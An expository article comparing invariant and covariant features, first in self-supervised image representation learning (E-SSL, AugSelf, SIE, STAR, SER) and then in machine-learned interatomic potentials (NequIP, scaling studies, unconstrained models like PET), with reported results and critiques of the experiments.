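The designer of a detector can choose what it should ignore, but a general-purpose image network has to serve many tasks that require different information. Colour often helps to identify a flower's species but is almost irrelevant to identifying a car's model.

Learning to ignore colour makes contrastive training much more effective. In *Equivariant Contrastive Learning* (2021), Dangovski, Jing and colleagues trained SimCLR on CIFAR-10 with only cropping and mirroring as augmentations, and linear evaluation gave 77.0% accuracy. Adding colour changes and conversion to greyscale raised this to 92.0%. Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, so a network that registers colour can probably match them without recognising what they show.

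In *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained SimSiam networks with colour changes of increasing strength. As the changes became stronger, the representations contained less information about colour, and linear classifiers became worse at identifying flowers and food.

### Predicting the transformation

One way to train for both properties is to keep the invariance loss and add a second loss that makes the network register a chosen transformation. Dangovski and colleagues call their version equivariant self-supervised learning (E-SSL). They first tested seven transformations, one at a time, on a SimCLR network that otherwise used only crops. Training the network to ignore the change gave better features for mirroring and conversion to grey, while training it to predict the change worked better for quarter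 turns, upside-down flips, shuffling, blur and inverted colours.

They chose quarter turns for the full method. Its loss is

contrastive loss + λ × (error in predicting g from f(gx)),

where g is one of the four rotations and λ sets the weight of the second task. On CIFAR-10, linear evaluation rose from 92.0% to 94.1%. Adding rotated copies as positives instead, so that the network learned to ignore rotation, reduced it to 86.3%. On ImageNet the gain was smaller, from 71.9% to 72.5% after 800 passes through the data.

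These tests all measure classification, for which the angle is irrelevant. In a further experiment, Dangovski and colleagues predicted an optical property of photonic crystals, materials with a repeating structure that steers light. By the laws of physics, this property does not change when the repeating pattern shifts or rotates. Training for sensitivity to such a change nevertheless reduced the error slightly, from 0.987% to 0.974% on one dataset and from 3.122% to 3.091% on another, while training for invariance increased it slightly. In both cases the change disturbed a regularity in the data, such as a shape that always sat in the centre. Knowing that a label is invariant is therefore not enough to tell which property is better for training.

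The method can't rely on a typical orientation if the images already occur in every orientation. Dangovski and colleagues adapted it to this case by giving the predictor the representations of both the original and the rotated image, so it only had to identify the rotation between them. A linear classifier could then predict an image's orientation from the representation with 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.1% with SimCLR's representation.

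As evidence of covariance, they report that the average cosine similarity between the representations of an image's four rotations fell to about 0.3 during training. This shows that the representations are sensitive to rotation, but they could move apart in a different way for each image. Wang, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that research on training without labels uses "equivariance" loosely to mean any awareness of a transformation.

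AugSelf, the method of Lee and colleagues, instead trains the network to predict how two augmented copies differ. If one crop is centred 30% of the way across the photograph and the other 70%, the network has to recover the difference, 40% of the width, from the two representations. It also has to recover the differences in crop size, brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. The invariance loss still pulls the two copies together, but usually through a small extra network that is discarded after training, which leaves the representation itself some freedom to keep information that the loss would otherwise remove.

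AugSelf raised the linear evaluation accuracy of SimSiam networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes from 88.1% to 90.7% on flowers and from 61.5% to 65.6% on food. It also reduced the error in a test of position, predicting the box around a bird, by 27%. In smaller networks, accuracy on flowers rose from 59.2% to 71.1% when the network predicted only the colour change, and to 62.1% when it predicted only the crop.

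When the network retained colour information, accuracy at naming car models rose in four of five comparisons and fell in the other, from 48.2% to 47.5%. A linear classifier can give colour no weight, and the information about crops may help with cars. The trade-off between cars and flowers is therefore smaller than the usual example suggests, at least for a classifier trained on labels.

More recent tests with other networks are less favourable. When Lee, Kim and colleagues added AugSelf to MoCo-v3, a contrastive method, and trained a small vision transformer on all of ImageNet, accuracy under linear evaluation fell from 68.4% to 67.6%. Object detection also got worse, even though that task depends on position. The benefit reported in 2021 appeared with convolutional networks and smaller training sets, and it does not necessarily carry over to other settings.

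### Dividing the representation

Predicting the transformation from two representations does not provide a g′ that maps one representation to the other. Garrido, Najman and LeCun (2023) therefore trained such a map in *Self-Supervised Learning of Split Invariant Equivariant Representations*. Their method, SIE, also divides the representation into an invariant half and a covariant half.

They needed images with known transformations that were harder than rotating a flat picture, so they rendered 52,472 three-dimensional objects from 55 classes, each with 50 random combinations of pose, lighting colour and floor colour. Turning an object hides some parts of its surface and reveals other parts, so no operation on the pixels of one picture can produce the picture of the object in another pose, but the rotation between the two poses is still known.

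Each half of the representation passes through its own small network, which gives the embeddings u and v. For two pictures of an object that differ by a rotation g, the main part of the loss is

10 ‖u − u′‖² + 4.5 ‖M_g v − v′‖²,

where the primes mark the second picture. The first term asks for invariance and the second for covariance. Further terms keep the embeddings varied and discourage the halves from duplicating each other.

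The construction of M_g matters. Earlier methods gave a single linear layer the embedding and the rotation side by side. Such a layer can set the weights for the rotation to zero and return the embedding unchanged, and in Garrido and colleagues' experiments this happened every time. Their own map takes the four numbers (a, b, c, d) that describe a rotation in three dimensions and forms the matrix

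M_g = aM₁ + bM₂ + cM₃ + dM₄,

with M₁ to M₄ learned. There is no constant term, so the matrix cannot be the identity for every rotation.

The table compares SIE with VICReg, the invariant method it builds on, and with two versions of SimCLR. Rotation and colour scores are R², the share of the variation that a predictor explains. A score of 1 is perfect, and always guessing the average gives 0.

| Representation | Class (%) | Rotation (R²) | Colour (R²) |
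|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg | 84.7 | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| SIE, both halves | 82.9 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| SIE, invariant half | 82.1 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| SIE, covariant half | 80.3 | 0.73 | 0.02 |
| SimCLR | 86.7 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| SimCLR with AugSelf | 85.1 | 0.75 | 0.12 |

SIE did much better than VICReg on pose but scored 1.8 points lower in classification. It did not improve on colour, because the loss did not require the network to keep colour information. The division between the two halves is also incomplete. The class can be identified from the covariant half almost as well as from the invariant half, probably because predicting how an object looks from another side requires information about what the object is.

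SimCLR with AugSelf did better than SIE on both class and rotation, but its training task was identical to the rotation test, and it provides no map M_g. To test the maps, Garrido and colleagues used M_g to predict the embedding of an object in a new pose, then found which of the object's 50 pictures had the nearest embedding. This was the correct picture 30% of the time with SIE and 5% with EquiMod, which used the same kind of map but did not divide the representation. Guessing would be correct 2% of the time. Dividing the representation therefore helped to make the change in the embedding predictable.

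A network trained to be covariant to a second transformation may have less room to represent the first. *Equivariant Representation Learning for Augmentation-based Self-Supervised Learning via Image Reconstruction* (2024) reports a test in which SIE was trained to be covariant to colour as well as rotation. Adding colour raised the colour score from 0.05 to 0.98 but lowered the rotation score from 0.72 to 0.50. Classification hardly changed, at 80.9% compared with 82.0%. Garrido and colleagues found only a slight loss on rotation when they trained for both properties, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

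### Predicting one view from another

In SIE, the map is linear and the division fixes how much of the vector goes to each property. In *Learning and Leveraging World Models in Visual Representation Learning*, Garrido, Assran and colleagues (2024) replaced both with a large predictor whose strength determines how covariant the encoder becomes. They call the system an Image World Model.

The encoder receives x, a damaged copy of an image with changed colours and missing patches. Sometimes x is also grey, blurred or has some brightness values inverted. A slowly updated copy of the encoder computes a representation of y, a cleaner version of the image. The predictor receives the representation of x, the positions of the missing patches and a description a of the colour and blur changes that separate x from y. It predicts the representation of y at the missing positions, and the loss is the squared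 error.

Without the description a, the predictor has no information about which colours to restore. The encoder can then reduce the error only by leaving out whatever the changes affect, which makes it invariant. A strong predictor that receives a can correct for the change, so the encoder can keep the colour. A predictor too weak to use a has the same effect as one that never receives it.

Garrido and colleagues tested whether the predictor could apply a given change by comparing its output with the representations of 256 altered versions of the image and recording the rank of the correct one. The score is the average of 1 divided by the rank, so a perfect score is 1. Without a description of the changes, the predictor scored 0.00. With it, a 12-layer predictor scored 0.09 and an 18-layer one scored 0.79. Stronger colour changes raised the 12-layer predictor's score to 0.81, apparently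 because it could no longer do well enough by ignoring them. Results also varied between runs, and in one set of experiments covariance to colour changes emerged in one of five runs with 12 layers and four of five with 18.

They then compared an invariant system with a covariant one on ImageNet. "Attentive" evaluation uses a small reader that can attend selectively to patches.

| What the researchers trained on the labels | Invariant (%) | Covariant (%) |
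|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier only | 74.5 | 67.5 |
| Attentive reader only | 77.0 | 75.1 |
| Predictor, with the encoder frozen | 81.3 | 83.3 |
| Encoder, without the predictor | 83.3 | 82.9 |
| Encoder and predictor | 82.7 | 84.4 |

The covariant encoder was 7 points worse than the invariant one with a linear classifier, but 2 points better when the predictor was used to read its output. It still held the information about the classes, but in a form that a linear classifier could not use as well. The same reversal occurred in segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel. The invariant encoder scored 45.6 and the covariant one 44.2 when the researchers trained only the encoder, but the scores were 45.7 and 46.8 when they trained the predictor.

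The comparison is flawed because the invariant system's predictor had 12 layers and the covariant system's had 18. When Garrido and colleagues replaced each predictor with an untrained one of the same size before training on the labels, the results were 80.5% and 81.5%, respectively. About half of the covariant system's 2-point advantage therefore does not depend on what its predictor had learned earlier, and may come from the predictor's greater depth.

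All these methods require a known transformation. For natural pairs such as video frames, the method of Zhang and colleagues infers r, its variable for the change, from the two images and uses it to adjust the first representation towards the second. This could fail trivially if r contained a copy of the second representation, so a penalty limits how much r can add to what the first image already determines. For example, if a car may turn left or right, r needs to hold only the direction of the turn.

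### Sharing what the two tasks have in common

The class information in SIE's covariant half suggests that the two kinds of training need some of the same features. *Soft Task-Aware Routing of Experts for Equivariant Representation Learning* (Jeon, Jang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with photographs of the Moon. The same picture can appear to show a crater or a dome, depending on where the viewer thinks the light comes from. A viewer who knows either the shape or the direction of the light can work out the other.

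Methods such as EquiMod place two separate networks on top of the encoder, one for each loss. According to Jeon and colleagues, both networks then learn the shared features, which wastes capacity. Their method, STAR, replaces the two with a common set of small networks, called experts, and two routers. For each image, one router assigns weights to the experts for the invariance loss and the other does so for the covariance loss:

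z_inv = Σₖ sₖ Eₖ(f(x)),  z_cov = Σₖ tₖ Eₖ(f(x)).

Here Eₖ is the k-th expert, and the weights sₖ and tₖ each add up to 1. An expert with a large weight in both sums serves both tasks. In a network with eight experts, training produced one shared expert, five that mainly served invariance and two that mainly served covariance. After training, the researchers discard the experts and keep only the encoder, so STAR adds no computation when the encoder is used.

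Jeon and colleagues trained every method on the same 100 ImageNet classes, starting from SimCLR. The "transfer" column gives the average linear evaluation score on eleven other datasets, and the last column gives a score for object detection with a frozen encoder.

| Method | Transfer | Flowers | Cars | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 68.4 | 88.4 | 47.1 | 47.96 |
| AugSelf | 69.2 | 89.7 | 47.5 | 48.00 |
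| EquiMod | 69.7 | 90.3 | 48.9 | 48.52 |
| STAR | 71.2 | 91.5 | 51.5 | 48.85 |

STAR improved results on both flowers and cars, with a larger gain on cars. In object detection, it gained less than a point over SimCLR. On the 100 training classes, it scored 84.83%, practically the same as EquiMod's 84.81%, so routing helped mainly with new datasets.

STAR's representations were also easier to predict after a transformation. In smaller networks trained on a different set of images, the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual representations was 0.98, compared with 0.74 for SimCLR. But a higher covariance score does not guarantee more useful features. CARE, a method that encourages augmentations to act as rotations of the representation, scored higher than EquiMod on the same test (0.97 compared with 0.91), but its networks averaged 48.7% on the eleven datasets, while EquiMod averaged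 49.5% and STAR 53.1%.

Jeon and colleagues attribute STAR's gains to less duplication. As they added experts, the experts' outputs became less correlated and transfer improved. But adding experts also enlarges the module during training, so this trend alone does not establish the cause. A simpler version with three experts (one for each task and one shared) already averaged 70.9%, which suggests most of the benefit comes from sharing rather than from the routers.

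### Covariance in the middle, invariance at the end

STAR still applies both losses to the output of the same encoder. Soft Equivariance Regularization (SER), which Lee, Kim and colleagues published in March 2026, applies only the usual invariance loss to the final representation and applies the covariance loss to a middle layer.

Lee, Kim and colleagues call the grid of patch vectors in a vision transformer a token map. Most vision transformers also have an extra vector that gathers information from all patches and becomes the final representation. This vector has no position in the grid, so a rotation cannot move it. SER therefore adds it only after the layer with the covariance loss, which is the third of twelve layers in the main experiments.

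For the covariance loss, the network receives two versions of an image, g₁x and g₂x, each with a random combination of quarter turn, mirroring and change of scale. The transformation from the first version to the second is

g = g₂g₁⁻¹.

If the first view is turned by 90 degrees and the second by 270, g is a half turn. SER applies g to the first token map and compares the result with the second. This operation on the map, g′, is always known in advance and needs no training. For instance, a quarter turn anticlockwise moves the vector at the top right of the grid to the top left. Rotations and mirroring only rearrange the vectors, while a change of scale requires interpolation between them.

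The comparison applies the standard contrastive loss to each patch. The anchor is a vector in the rearranged map, the positive is the vector at the same position in the second map, and the negatives are all patches of the other images in the batch. The two versions also have their colours changed independently, and SER defines no g′ for these changes, so the third layer learns to register geometric changes and ignore colour changes.

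Crops have no such g′. If one crop shows a dog's head and the other its legs, no rearrangement of the first grid can produce the second. But the invariance loss depends heavily on crops, so SER keeps them and sets aside 1% of each batch, about 20 of 2,048 images, for uncropped versions. The covariance loss uses only these, and the invariance loss uses the whole batch. This adds less than 1% to the computation.

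The loss takes its negatives only from other images, so it does not push the patches of one image apart. A network could satisfy it by giving all patches of an image the same vector, as long as different images had different vectors. Rearranging a map of identical vectors changes nothing, so the map would be invariant. This does not seem to have happened completely, since a classifier could still identify the rotation from SER's final layer with 96.6% accuracy. Lee, Kim and colleagues do not report the same test for MoCo-v3 alone, so SER's effect on rotation information is unknown.

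Adding SER to MoCo-v3 raised linear evaluation accuracy on ImageNet from 68.44% to 69.28%. A control with the same uncropped, rotated images but no covariance loss reached 68.82%, so the changed images account for 0.38 points of the gain and the covariance loss for 0.46. SER also improved two other training methods, DINO by 0.26 points and Barlow Twins by 0.68.

The gain was larger in object detection with a frozen encoder. Mean average precision (mAP), which measures how accurately a model finds objects, names them and places boxes around them, rose from 22.5 to 24.2. AugSelf reduced it to 19.7 in the same test. Object detection should benefit from covariance, but without a control for the changed images, we cannot tell how much of the 1.7-point gain came from the covariance loss.

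SER also made classification more robust, and not only to geometric changes. On a benchmark of slightly altered photographs, accuracy rose by 1.2 points for rotated images and 1.1 points for images with added noise. Rotations also do not explain most of the improvement on ImageNet. With only changes of scale, and no quarter turns or mirroring, accuracy was still 69.12%. With mirroring alone, it was 68.67%, below the control.

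Accuracy also depends on the settings. Setting aside 2% of each batch instead of 1% reduced it to 68.30%, slightly below plain MoCo-v3. Raising the weight of the covariance loss from 0.5 to 5 reduced it to 68.73%, below the control. Lee, Kim and colleagues describe the method as stable across a reasonable range, but these results suggest that the range is narrow.

The table shows the results of moving the covariance loss to later layers. The scores for rotation and mirroring are cosine similarities between the rearranged final map and the map of the transformed image.

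| Layer with covariance loss | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Rotation score | Mirroring score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (MoCo-v3) | 68.44 | 0.804 | 0.870 |
| 3 | 69.28 | 0.840 | 0.881 |
| 9 | 68.72 | 0.888 | 0.886 |
| 12 | 68.18 | 0.924 | 0.892 |

Applying the covariance loss at later layers raised the final layer's covariance scores but lowered accuracy. With the loss at the twelfth layer, accuracy was 1.1 points lower than with it at the third, and slightly lower than with no covariance loss. Part of the rise in covariance scores could come from patches becoming more alike, since a map with the same vector in every patch would score a perfect 1.

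Lee, Kim and colleagues also moved the covariance losses of two older methods from the last layer to the third. EquiMod improved from 68.95% to 69.51% and AugSelf from 67.55% to 68.23%. The move removed most of AugSelf's disadvantage relative to plain MoCo-v3, but AugSelf still scored lower.

### Is the conflict inherent?

A vector can have both properties under one transformation if one part of it stays the same while another part changes. Take a point in the plane again, with coordinates (x, y), and suppose a linear classifier must tell points at distance 5 from the origin from points at distance 10, with all directions equally common. The classifier computes w₁x + w₂y + b. The first two terms each average to zero over a full circle, so the average score is b at both distances, and no choice of weights separates the two circles. The coordinates contain the distance, but extracting it requires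 a nonlinear function.

If we add the distance r as a third number, the representation (x, y, r) is covariant, because a rotation turns (x, y) and leaves r unchanged, and a linear classifier can solve the task perfectly using r. The conflict in this example arises because the representation has no room for r or the reader is too simple to compute it. The Image World Models results fit this account, because the covariant encoder's disadvantage disappeared with a more powerful reader.

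One experiment seems to count against giving one network both properties. Dangovski and colleagues trained half of the representation to ignore quarter turns and the other half to register them. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 91.3%, compared with 94.1% when the whole representation was trained to register rotation and 92.0% when rotation was left out of training. They conclude that a representation should be either sensitive or insensitive to a given transformation. But training the whole representation to ignore rotation had reduced accuracy to 86.3%, so invariance to rotation was itself harmful for these mostly upright photographs, and half of the representation was still trained for it. In a related test, restricting one of the losses to half of the representation without requiring invariance to rotation lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points. In SIE's data, by contrast, objects appear in many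 poses, and an invariant half is useful.

Jeon and colleagues measured more directly whether the two losses push the encoder's weights in opposite directions. A gradient is the direction in which a loss would change the network's weights, and directly opposed gradients have a cosine similarity of −1. In EquiMod, the gradients from the invariant and covariant networks had an average similarity of 0.59, so they pointed in largely the same direction. In STAR, the average similarity between experts was 0.30. These averages can hide conflicts in particular layers or images, but they are evidence against a general conflict between the two aims.

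*In-Context Symmetries* (2024) tries to avoid a permanent choice between invariance and covariance by conditioning a single network on a context. The context determines which property the network should have for a transformation such as rotation or a change of colour. The same encoder could then ignore colour for cars and register it for flowers, if it receives the right context for each.

For SER, covariance in the last layer does not always reduce accuracy. Applying the covariance loss to the twelfth layer alone did reduce it, but applying the loss to all twelve layers gave 69.21%, almost as high as applying it to the third layer alone. The early layers may need to represent the geometry in an orderly way first so that the last layer can do so without losing class information, but Lee, Kim and colleagues did not test this explanation.

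## Invariant and covariant features in models of molecules

Molecules allow a cleaner comparison of invariant and covariant features than images do. Rotating an isolated molecule leaves its energy unchanged and rotates the force on each atom with it. These rules hold for every molecule and every angle, whereas researchers working with photographs have to judge whether a rotation matters for the task. Rotating an image can also hide parts of the object or lose detail between pixels, but rotating atomic coordinates does neither.

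The networks in this comparison are *interatomic potentials*. They take the positions and chemical elements of a group of atoms and predict the energy and the forces. Chemists use them in simulations in place of quantum-mechanical calculations, which are accurate but slow.

### Covariant forces from an invariant energy

The force on an atom is the direction in which the energy falls fastest, multiplied by the rate of the fall:

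F(x) = −∇E(x),

where x contains the positions of all the atoms. Suppose that the energy is invariant, so that E(Rx) = E(x) for every rotation R. Differentiating both sides, as for the score field of a diffusion model, gives

F(Rx) = R F(x).

The forces are covariant, and g′ is the rotation itself.

For example, suppose an atom at (x, y) has energy (x² + y²)/2, which depends only on its distance from the origin. The force on it is then (−x, −y), so at (3, 4) the force is (−3, −4). A quarter turn anticlockwise moves the atom to (−4, 3), where the force is (4, −3). This is the original force rotated by the same quarter turn.

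A network can therefore produce exactly covariant forces without any covariant internal features, by predicting an invariant energy and differentiating it. This leaves open whether the features used to compute the energy should be invariant or covariant.

### What distances leave out

Suppose an atom has two neighbours, both at distance 1. They may lie on opposite sides of it or form a right angle with it. The difference matters in chemistry. For example, the three atoms of carbon dioxide lie in a straight line, while those of water form a bend. If the central atom receives only the distances to its neighbours, it gets the values 1 and 1 in both arrangements.

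Now suppose the central atom receives an arrow of length 1 pointing to each neighbour, and the arrows are added. Opposite arrows cancel, so their sum has length 0. Arrows at a right angle, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), add up to (1, 1), which has length √2. The sum is covariant because it turns with the molecule, but its length is invariant. By computing a covariant feature first, the network obtains an invariant feature that it could not compute from the distances to the central atom.

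In general, for n arrows of length 1, the squared length of the sum is

n + 2 Σ cos θ,

summed over all pairs of neighbours, where θ is the angle between the two arrows. One addition per neighbour thus gives the network information about every angle. Thirty neighbours form 435 pairs, so listing the angles separately would take much longer.

Distances alone can distinguish the two arrangements if the network connects the two neighbours, which are 2 apart in the straight arrangement and about 1.41 apart in the bent one. To save computation, most potentials connect only atoms closer than a fixed cutoff. A cutoff of 3 connects the neighbours in both arrangements, so the network can use the difference in distance. If the cutoff is 1.2, the neighbours are not connected, and a network that uses only distances cannot tell the arrangements apart, however many layers it has.

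The sum of the arrows is zero both for four neighbours at the corners of a square and for four at the corners of a tetrahedron, so it cannot distinguish the two arrangements. The network can tell them apart by adding up products of coordinates, such as x² and xy, instead of the coordinates themselves. Researchers rank features by *order*. Order 0 is a plain number that rotation leaves unchanged, order 1 is an arrow, and higher orders describe finer angular patterns.

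### NequIP

*E(3)-Equivariant Graph Neural Networks for Data-Efficient and Accurate Interatomic Potentials* (Batzner, Musaelian and colleagues, 2021) tested the value of these features directly. In its network, NequIP, each atom has features of several orders. Each layer combines the features of an atom's neighbours with a filter, which is a learned function of the distance multiplied by a fixed function of the direction. All the learned weights are in the distance part, so training cannot break the symmetry. The last step uses only the invariant features to compute an energy for each atom, adds up the energies and differentiates the total to get the forces.

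The researchers varied the highest order NequIP could use. At order 0, it is an ordinary invariant network based on distances. They trained a separate network for each of ten small molecules, using 1,000 arrangements of the molecule's atoms, 50 of which served only to monitor training. The table gives the average error in the forces for six of the molecules, in thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström. GemNet is a competing network whose invariant features include angles as well as distances.

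| Molecule | Order 0 | Up to order 1 | Up to order 2 | Up to order 3 | GemNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirin | 41.9 | 12.9 | 8.7 | 8.5 | 9.5 |
| Benzene | 10.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Ethanol | 13.7 | 7.6 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Naphthalene | 20.1 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Toluene | 27.2 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Uracil | 25.8 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.8 |

Across the ten molecules, adding arrows reduced the error by between 45% and 96%. Higher orders usually reduced it further, but by much less.

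Part of the improvement could have come from size, because a network with arrows has more weights and features. Batzner and colleagues therefore trained two larger invariant networks on aspirin, one matching the order-1 network in number of weights and the other in number of features. The results were qualitatively the same.

GemNet's features are invariant, yet it did better than NequIP with arrows alone on five of the six molecules. Much of the large gap between order 0 and order 1 therefore seems to come from the missing angles rather than from invariance itself. With features up to order 3, NequIP still did better than GemNet on all six, though the two networks differ in other ways too.

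Covariant features also changed how fast the network learned. The error of a trained network usually falls with the number N of training examples as

error ≈ a N⁻ᵇ.

With ten times the data, the error falls to 32% of its previous value if b is 0.5, and to 10% if b is 1. In earlier work, different methods trained on the same data tended to have different values of a but nearly the same b. The order-0 network followed this pattern on aspirin, while the networks with covariant features had a larger b. Going beyond order 1 lowered the error but did not increase b further. The same was true of liquid water, with between 10 and 1,000 training structures.

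They trained NequIP on 133 structures of water and ice and compared it with DeepMD, an earlier network trained on 133,500. NequIP's force error on liquid water was 12.2, compared with 40.4 for DeepMD. But NequIP predicted energies less accurately. Its energy errors were 1.7 on liquid water and 12.7 on one form of ice, compared with 1.0 and 0.8 for DeepMD. When the researchers gave energy more weight in training, NequIP's energy errors on ice fell, but its force errors rose above DeepMD's on three of the four parts of the data. The networks also differ in more than covariance, so the experiment that varied only the order is better evidence of covariance's effect.

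### What invariant layers cannot distinguish

*On the Expressive Power of Geometric Graph Neural Networks* (Joshi, Bodnar and colleagues, 2023) proves that covariant features can be more than a convenience, even when an invariant network is given the angles. Its theorems concern networks in which each atom exchanges information only with its neighbours. In an invariant network of this kind, each atom passes on plain numbers, which may describe its own neighbourhood completely, including every distance and angle. In a covariant network, each atom also passes on features that turn with the molecule.

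Two molecules each have a straight row of four atoms, with one more atom attached at each end and sticking out sideways. In one molecule the attached atoms point to the same side of the row, and in the other they point to opposite sides. Any one atom, together with its direct neighbours, looks the same in both molecules after a suitable rotation or reflection. An invariant network therefore computes the same numbers for that atom in both molecules, however many layers it has. A covariant network can pass the direction of each attached atom along the row until the two directions meet and can be compared. In theory, three layers are enough.

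Joshi and colleagues prove that the best possible covariant network distinguishes everything the best invariant one does, and more. Invariant networks of this kind also cannot determine some properties of a whole molecule, such as the volume of the box that encloses it. Joshi and colleagues compare this limitation with Hinton and colleagues' objection to invariant vision networks.

The theorem has a limited scope, because invariant and covariant networks are equally powerful if every atom is connected to every other, which is practical for molecules with tens of atoms. An invariant network can also use additional measurements that span several bonds, as GemNet does. The advantage of covariance should thus be greatest in large structures, such as proteins, where each atom can exchange information only with nearby atoms. The theorem also assumes ideal networks that lose no information. When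 Joshi and colleagues trained real networks on such chains, some covariant ones needed more layers than the theory requires, perhaps because features of fixed size could not preserve the directions reliably over several steps.

A further experiment shows why the order of the features matters. The arrows to two opposite neighbours cancel whichever way their common axis points, so arrows cannot represent its direction. The double-angle representation (x² − y², 2xy) has the same value for both neighbours, so their contributions add up. Networks limited to arrows could not distinguish two orientations of such a structure and scored 50%, while networks with features up to order 2 scored 100%. A structure that looks the same after a fifth of a turn required order 5, and one that looks the same after a tenth required order 10.

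### Built in or learned from rotated copies

NequIP's covariance is built into its architecture. A network without built-in covariance can instead train on rotated copies of each structure, and with enough data and computation it might learn covariance well enough.

Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, estimate how many copies different symmetries would require. They assume that a potential changes noticeably when an atom moves by 0.1 ångström. An atom 4 ångström from the centre can lie anywhere on a sphere, which gives

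4π × 4² / 0.1² ≈ 20,000

distinguishable positions. This is manageable, especially since large datasets contain similar groups of atoms in many orientations. The figure leaves out the additional turn about the line to that atom, which would multiply it by about 250. Learning that identical atoms are interchangeable would be hopeless by comparison, because 30 neighbours can be listed in 30! orders, a number with 33 digits. Nearly all current networks therefore build in that symmetry, and the debate is mainly about rotations.

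Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, compared the two approaches on a task with rigid objects instead of molecules. Each network had to predict the positions of several colliding objects at one moment from their positions at two others. One was a standard transformer, and the other was a transformer with covariance to rotations, reflections and shifts built in.

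With little data, the covariant transformer did much better than the standard one, but training the standard one on rotated copies closed this gap after thousands of passes through the data. With practically unlimited data, the covariant transformer still reached about half the error for the same number of arithmetic operations. This advantage stayed roughly constant over a thousandfold range of computing budgets. The researchers' fitted curves imply an error ratio of 2.3 at the smallest budget and 1.8 at the largest, but the uncertainty is too large to show that the advantage shrinks. They also caution that counting operations may overstate the covariant network's advantage, since two networks with equal counts could differ tenfold in training time.

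In a larger study of molecules, *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) found an advantage that grows with scale. They trained four types of network on up to 34 million molecular structures and measured how the error falls as computation increases. The last column of the table converts their exponents into the share of the error that remains after a tenfold increase in computation.

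| Network | Inner features | Exponent | Error remaining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic message-passing network | unconstrained | 0.142 | 72 |
| EGNN | covariant, arrows only | 0.173 | 67 |
| GemNet-OC | invariant, with angles | 0.255 | 56 |
| eSEN | covariant, order 2 or higher | 0.403 | 40 |

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that one should not rely on a network to learn the symmetry by itself. Their results do not favour covariant over invariant features in general, since GemNet-OC, which is invariant, improved faster than EGNN, which is covariant. The four networks also differ in many ways besides symmetry. A comparison within eSEN is more informative. Raising its highest order from 2 to 4 increased the exponent. Batzner and colleagues saw no such change beyond order 1, but they used at most 1,000 structures.

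Adding rotated copies of the training structures did not remove the unconstrained network's disadvantage. Five copies per structure made training take six times as much computation and left the scaling exponent for computation unchanged. When the researchers trained on only 1% of the data, repeated 100 times, rotated copies did prevent the network from memorising the structures, but the performance gap between it and eSEN still grew with computation.

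Unconstrained networks could be stronger than the ones tested in this study. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used a basic design because ordinary transformers trained unstably on this task and each model had to fit on a single graphics processor. They also left out pretraining on noisy structures, which Orb, a well-known unconstrained potential, relies on.

### Large models without built-in covariance

The best-known departure from built-in covariance is AlphaFold 3, the 2024 version of Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structures of proteins and other biological molecules. AlphaFold 2 computed its final structure with a module that was covariant by design. AlphaFold 3 replaced this module with a diffusion model without this constraint, which learns from randomly rotated copies of the training structures. According to Brehmer and colleagues, AlphaFold 3's developers found that covariant architectures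 offered no benefit.

AlphaFold 3 shows that a leading system can do without built-in covariance, but it isn't a controlled comparison, because its developers also changed much else. Exact covariance also matters less for predicting protein structures than for running simulations. A predicted structure is equally correct in any orientation, while a simulation uses predicted forces at every step, so small systematic errors can build up.

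Unconstrained potentials have nevertheless become competitive in simulation too. *MatRIS* (2026) divides current potentials into invariant, covariant and unconstrained types, and describes the unconstrained type as about as fast to run as the invariant. Bigi and colleagues scaled up an unconstrained potential, the Point-Edge Transformer (PET), in which the connections between an atom and its neighbours exchange information freely. They report that on large datasets PET can be more accurate and faster than potentials with built-in constraints, though unconstrained networks often need more passes through the data. This conflicts with Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's advice, most likely because PET is a much stronger unconstrained design than theirs.

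How closely PET obeys the symmetry depends on what it predicts. Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, rotated test structures, rotated the predictions back and measured how much they varied. The typical variation was 10% of the model's total error for energies and 31% for forces that the network predicts directly instead of by differentiating an energy. By the Pythagorean rule of Elesedy and Zaidi, squared errors add, so a violation of 31% accounts for roughly a tenth of the squared error. Averaging the predictions over all rotations would reduce the force error by only about 5%.

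If even this is too much, a simulation can apply a new random rotation to the structure at every time step, so that the violations do not accumulate in one direction. Bigi and colleagues point out that a slight violation may even help when a program searches for a stable structure. Exactly covariant forces preserve the symmetry of a symmetrical arrangement, so the search can get stuck in an unstable one, while a potential that slightly violates the symmetry can escape from it.

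Built-in covariance also requires more computation as the order of the features rises. Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) note in *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* that the computation needed for the simplest way of combining features grows as the sixth power of the highest order, so doubling the order requires 64 times as much. Designers therefore rarely go beyond order 4. But in some crystals, each atom has six neighbours arranged like the faces of a die, and all the direction-dependent features below order 4 cancel.

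Abbott and colleagues tested the consequences on slightly disordered gold, whose atoms have nearly this kind of symmetry. They fitted MACE, a covariant network, to electronic properties of one structure and tested it on 99 others. MACE often did no better than predicting zero when a property was of higher order than its basic features. It generalised well when its basic features were of high enough order. The failure therefore comes from limiting the order of the features to save computation, not from covariance itself. PET has no such limit, and larger versions of it were more accurate and closer to covariant.

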